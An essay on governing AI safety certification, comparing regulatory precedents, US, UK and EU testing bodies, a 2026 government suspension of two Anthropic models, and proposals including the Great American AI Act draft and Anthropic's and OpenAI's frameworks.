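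Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors may push these companies to launch faster. The difference could also arise because listed companies sell more units and have better systems for finding faults, in which case some private companies' devices may have problems that nobody has noticed.

The researchers proposed requiring tests on patients before clearance, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A temporary clearance would let useful software reach hospitals quickly while giving the manufacturer a strong reason to finish its studies. It would suit frequent, correctable faults, such as a program misreading some scans, but would poorly handle a risk that could cause a catastrophe before the confirming data arrived.

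### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

Even a public reviewer with good standards has to decide where to look. The first Gujarat experiment changed how factories got their private auditors. In a second, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the same economists studied the government's own inspections. They worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspection at one group of plants. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not choose where to make them.

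Plants inspected twice as often complied only slightly more. The researchers suspected poor targeting, since the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. As the first experiment showed, the dirtiest plants were the most likely to face serious penalties, so a visit to a plant just over the limit often changed little.

The researchers built a mathematical model of the regulator to separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of choosing which plants to visit. In the model, the regulator has an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The researchers used data from the experiment to estimate how strongly the regulator favoured plants it suspected of polluting heavily. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator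 expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

The researchers then simulated different policies. In the simulations, inspections of factories chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate does not come directly from the experiment. The model also assumes that the regulator is trying to cut pollution, so it would not describe an agency that steers inspectors away from factories it favors.

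Whether random assignment helps depends on who would otherwise choose and what they want. It improved the private audits because factories, which preferred lenient auditors, could no longer choose their own. In government inspections, it took discretion away from officials who were mostly trying to find the worst offenders.

The regulator still had poor information, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. American workplace inspectors also seem able to choose their targets better. The conference paper *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. It estimated that better targeting could avert 66% more injuries at the inspected workplaces without raising costs.

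An agency that inspects only suspicious places will never learn what it is missing elsewhere, and a company that knows how to avoid suspicion can escape attention for years. Some random visits would help with both problems. If the regulator in Gujarat chose 90% of its inspections and picked the rest at random, it would lose only about 7% of the reduction in pollution, based on the threefold estimate. It would also get an unbiased sample of all the plants, which it could use to test and improve how it chooses where to inspect.

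## What powers governments have, or could have, over AI safety certificates

The FDA can keep a medical device off the American market because Congress gave it that power. No public body in the United States, Britain or the European Union routinely approves or refuses AI models before release. Governments do test models. In June 2026, an American government order led Anthropic to take two models offline, but the order relied on export controls instead of an AI safety law.

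### Three public testing bodies

In the United States, AI models are tested by a division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. CAISSI's budget would pay for 33 specialists and no computing if each cost $300,000 a year. Anthropic alone plans to spend at least 20 times that budget each year on evaluating AI.

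The centre also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 but fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

The British government set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 but gave it no legal powers over developers. Developers let it test their models by agreement, as they do with the American centre. Such an institute can still make models safer, because developers want to know about weaknesses before attackers find them. But a developer can release a model regardless of what the institute finds, and can refuse to share the next one.

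The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, which took effect in August 2026. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts to test it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

| | US CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
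|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on model safety |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Developers must give access on request |
| Legal powers over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Demand information, evaluate models, fine developers |
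| Power to stop a release | None | None | No advance approval, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

The power to withdraw a model probably matters more than the power to fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the hypothetical model that earns $20 million a week were its developer's only product, 3% would be about $31 million, or 11 days of revenue. A developer that skipped a ten-week delay could pay that fine and still make far more than if it had waited.

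### A secret test and a sudden order

The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks American companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for these tests, but it had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

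Test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons apply much less to the pass mark or to who decides, and outsiders need to know both to tell a strict review from a lenient one.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the government acted without any such review. It directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by disabling both models for everyone. According to ACA Group's *U.S. Government Orders Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. The company objected that the demonstrated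 problems were narrow and that other public models could reproduce them.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The 18-day suspension was shorter than the 30-day review the executive order requests, but it interrupted service for customers already using the models. The hypothetical model would have lost about $51 million in sales.

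Export controls are poorly suited to this job. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers to consider whether they need nationality checks for users. A company that already had such checks might have kept serving Americans, but a model that helps people break into computers is also dangerous when Americans use it. It is also hard to judge whether the order was justified, because the detailed account of the government's reasons came from Anthropic, which wanted the models back online.

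Washington has made several changes since the White House accord, but it is unclear how much force they have. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 October the government required AI companies to report and fix security incidents, but did not specify penalties. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November a White House task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The accord itself remains voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

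Limiting liability for companies that report incidents has an advantage over rewarding companies that obtain certificates, because it rewards disclosing bad news rather than obtaining good news.

### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December. A House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft did not do enough to address the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

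According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a frontier model developer with more than $500 million in revenue would write, publish and follow its own safety framework. It would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a certifier licensed by CAISI. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second check goes well beyond what auditors would do under the White House accord.

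IVOs would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general, who could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop something. Violations of the framework rules could also bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Even at the maximum, ten weeks of fines would total $70 million, compared with $200 million in sales for the hypothetical model, so deterrence would depend mainly on the threat of an injunction.

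The audits would occur at least twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asked for one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. This schedule would not delay releases, but a developer that released four major models a year would release about two between regular audits. Customers might use either model for months before an IVO examined it.

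The draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI development, probably including most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The override would expire after three years. If the federal centre remained weak during that time, states would have less power to make up for it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

The same month, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments with no legal force. Under the framework, developers would assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least one qualified outside evaluator would then publish its own view of each assessment.

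Developers would normally hire their own evaluators, but Anthropic acknowledged the danger of certifier shopping. It suggested that an agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund. These measures would give evaluators much of the protection that auditors had in Gujarat's experiment, but Anthropic presented them only as options.

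Anthropic also wants "a way to block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. In one version, an agency could fine a developer, forbid new releases or restrict existing models on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
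4. The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The third ground would remove a developer's reason to restrict an evaluator's access. The fourth could leave a gap, because Anthropic offers, as one safeguard against government overreach, a rule that the agency cannot act on its own assessment of the risk. Under that rule, if the developer and a qualified evaluator both wrongly concluded that the risk was low, the agency would have no ground for blocking the model, even if its own scientists disagreed. Developers would then have more reason to choose a lenient evaluator, since its approval would also keep the government from blocking the model.

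OpenAI published a blueprint for governing frontier AI at about the same time. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the blueprint as the weakest of the three on independence. Developers would hire their own auditors, CAISI would set only the audit method, and the government would advise but could not block a release. Fathom has promoted IVOs for two years, so it has a stake in the comparison. It also reads Anthropic's proposal as having CAISI decide what counts as safe enough, but Anthropic's text does not clearly give an agency that role.

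OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, published on 29 May, emphasises that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and budget it has. A certificate should therefore state which setup the evaluator tested, because a customer who adds tools may create a risk the evaluator never examined.

### State experiments with IVOs

Two states have taken up the IVO model. According to Fathom, Virginia ordered a formal study in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. In Connecticut's pilot, the state rather than the developer sets the safety outcomes, independent experts verify whether products meet them, and companies can use a favourable result to attract customers. Because the pilot is voluntary, a company that expects to fail can stay out.

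| | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the condition | The developer writes its framework, but the IVO can find it inadequate | The developer writes its framework; the law names the risks | CAISI sets only the audit method | The state |
| Who licenses evaluators | CAISI | Possibly an agency | Nobody | The state, in the usual IVO model |
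| Who picks and pays them | The developer hires the IVO | The developer engages them; random assignment and pooled funding are options | The developer hires the auditor | The company chooses, in the usual IVO model |
| Who decides whether it is met | The IVO | The developer and the evaluator each publish a judgment | The developer, after an outside audit | The independent experts |
| Who can block a release | A court, at an attorney general's request | An agency, possibly only through a court | Nobody | Nobody |

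### What a certificate could bring

A certificate can bring its holder permission to release an AI system, protection from lawsuits, cheaper insurance or government contracts. Each reward encourages developers to seek certification, but also makes a lenient verdict more valuable to them.

If the law requires a certificate before release, a lenient verdict is worth the full $200 million in the earlier example. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could ignore a refusal, so the certifier's decision would matter less. A compulsory certificate protects the public only if the certifier can withstand the extra pressure it creates.

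Protection from lawsuits is harder to justify because it is worth most to developers of dangerous models. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage that its developer would have to pay for, and another has a 5% chance. Full immunity is worth $10 million to the first developer and $500 million to the second, so the second has 50 times as much to gain from finding a lenient certifier.

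Dean Ball, who has proposed giving certified developers this protection, defended it in a discussion on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He doubted that the threat of lawsuits makes developers more careful about catastrophes, because the damages would ruin most of them and companies tend to ignore risks they couldn't survive. This is a reasonable point about small companies, but Ball made an exception for the biggest technology companies. The leading AI developers are now valuable enough to survive a $10 billion judgment, so the threat should still influence them.

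Participants suggested weaker forms of protection. A court could presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. If this presumption halved the victim's chance of winning, it would be worth $250 million to the developer of the more dangerous model. Another option would make a developer liable after all if the harm was serious enough for it to lose its certificate.

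American mortgage law offers a narrower model. A participant who works in that industry said it protects lenders from certain claims if a loan meets rules on documentation, fees and the borrower's debts. Officials can check most of those facts, so a lender has little to gain from reading the rules leniently. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer from some claims if it keeps its filters running and reports incidents on time, but not from claims that its model was too dangerous to release.

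An insurer that chooses the certifier will probably prefer an accurate one, since the insurer pays for the certifier's mistakes. But Ball thought few insurers would enter the market because nobody could calculate the risks. Another participant replied that certifiers would face the same difficulty, since they cannot reliably declare a risk acceptable if they cannot estimate it.

Government contracts are a more modest reward. Agencies could agree to buy only certified models, which would give developers a reason to seek certification but leave them free to sell uncertified models to other customers. However, an agency eager to use a particular model may also want the certifier to approve it.

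The table uses invented figures for a developer of the more dangerous model.

| Reward | Example | Value of a lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | Avoids a ten-week delay at $20 million a week | $200 million in sales |
| Full immunity from lawsuits | Removes a 5% chance of paying $10 billion | $500 million |
| Cheaper insurance | Cuts a $60 million premium by a third | $20 million |
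| Government contracts | Wins $300 million of business at a 30% profit | $90 million |

A certificate that brings both permission and immunity is worth the sum of the two rewards, $700 million. If the chance of detecting a deliberate lie is 10%, the penalty must exceed $7 billion by the earlier formula, compared with $2 billion for permission alone.

Anthropic recommends that complying with federal rules alone should not protect a developer from liability. The Great American AI Act draft would leave ordinary lawsuits against developers in place, but would protect IVOs from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. That protection would help small nonprofit evaluators that could not afford to defend a lawsuit. It would also remove the threat of lawsuits like those that eventually held TÜV accountable for failing to notice the breast implant fraud at PIP. Limiting the immunity to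 IVOs that had carried out the required checks would keep some of that threat.

### Taking a certificate away

A certificate can be revoked only if somebody notices that it is wrong and somebody has the power to cancel it. Revocation must also have clear consequences, because cancelling a voluntary label might only embarrass the developer.

Speed matters when a model is causing harm, but so does the chance to appeal. Anthropic suggests that in an emergency, an agency could impose restrictions that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. During the June suspension, customers lost access the same day. In less urgent cases, exempting essential users, such as hospitals, or giving customers time to switch to another model would reduce the disruption.

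A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But if it has published the weights, other people can keep running copies after the certificate is revoked. A certifier should therefore demand stronger evidence before approving a release of weights, since nobody can reverse it.

Under Ball's proposal, if a government revoked a certifier's licence, every developer relying on that certifier would lose its protection from lawsuits. Ball argued that this threat would make certifiers careful about the largest harms, but the effect on developers would also make the government reluctant to carry it out. If two certifiers each covered three of the six developers that signed the accord, revoking one licence would remove protection from three companies, including any that had done nothing wrong. A government could make the threat more believable by giving developers that were not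 at fault a few months to find another certifier, and by keeping their old certificates valid unless a review found a fault.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI could revoke an IVO's licence for a serious loss of independence, outdated methods or failure to follow the rules. The official summary does not list repeated false certificates as a separate ground, although CAISI might treat them as a sign of outdated methods.

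### RAND's study of seven other schemes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and ways to enforce them. Schemes that were weak in any of these four areas were less effective.

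By that standard, the American arrangements for AI are weak in all four areas. CAISI has a small budget, for example, and the accord has no penalties. Strengthening just one area would probably achieve little. A much larger testing centre could find more of the dangerous models but would still have no power to stop their release.

RAND compared four approaches to AI security. It expected compulsory government standards to bring the most security and compliance, but also the highest costs for industry. Authorising developers to sell to the federal government came next, with moderate effect and cost. The government could create this scheme through federal purchasing rules alone, but it would reach only companies that want government business, and overly strict requirements might deter them. Industry-run certification would be cheaper for companies but probably more lenient, and voluntary cooperation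 would have the least effect.

These rankings are informed judgments, not measurements of what each approach achieved. They also concern protecting models from theft and tampering, which is easier to check than whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. RAND generally advises matching the burden to the risk. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has good reason to accept compulsory rules, while someone who expects only moderate harm may prefer a voluntary scheme.

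### The case against a government veto

Governments have few people who can judge the most capable models, and an agency without them would either approve whatever it received or refuse out of caution. CAISI's current budget makes this a serious objection to government certification, though more funding could partly address it. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. An agency could also leave most of the testing to outside evaluators and keep the final decision, as the FDA does with some lower-risk devices, but it would still need enough experts to recognise a poor evaluation.

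Delay is a stronger objection to reviewing every release than to blocking a few. A 30-day review would cost the hypothetical developer about $86 million in sales, even if the model was safe. Starting the review during training would avoid much of this cost. The law would also have to settle what happens when reviewers miss the deadline. If the model is approved automatically, a developer can gain by submitting evidence late or overwhelming reviewers with documents, but if it stays blocked, an agency can refuse a model by doing nothing. As a compromise, the law could allow reviewers a single short extension, with written reasons, and restart the review period if the developer changed its evidence.

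Political pressure may be the hardest problem to solve. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money.

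A politically controlled agency could also use a veto to punish a company the president disliked. Anthropic's proposed safeguards address that danger by limiting the agency to listed violations, requiring it to treat similar models alike and letting developers appeal to a court. They do less to stop an agency from ignoring a dangerous model made by a company the president likes. The Great American AI Act draft offers some protection here, because state attorneys general could seek an injunction even if the federal government did not. Some might bring cases for political reasons, but they would have to convince a judge.

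Licensing private certifiers would also leave room for political pressure. One participant in the discussion with Ball feared that officials would put pressure on AI standards bodies, as they had on the organisations that accredit American universities. A government that can cancel a certifier's licence can influence its verdicts without a veto. Fixed terms and public reasons for any cancellation would make this harder.

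Large companies can also afford licensing more easily than small ones. If two evaluations a year cost $10 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Both American proposals reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, but a small company could still build a dangerous model. The draft act's audit requirement depends on revenue, so a company that spent billions on research before selling anything would be exempt. Anthropic would include companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, if they train large enough models. This would cover a rich newcomer, but probably not a small team that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be needed.

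The American government has a weak legal basis for a general veto. An executive order can ask companies to submit models for review, and export controls can restrict who uses them, but neither gives an agency clear authority to refuse a model on safety grounds. Congress could provide that authority, as it did for medical devices. Requiring the government to go to court, as the draft act does, would make an unlawful or poorly supported refusal less likely to stand. The government would also have to act before a dangerous model spread, whereas under a licensing law the developer would have to wait for permission.
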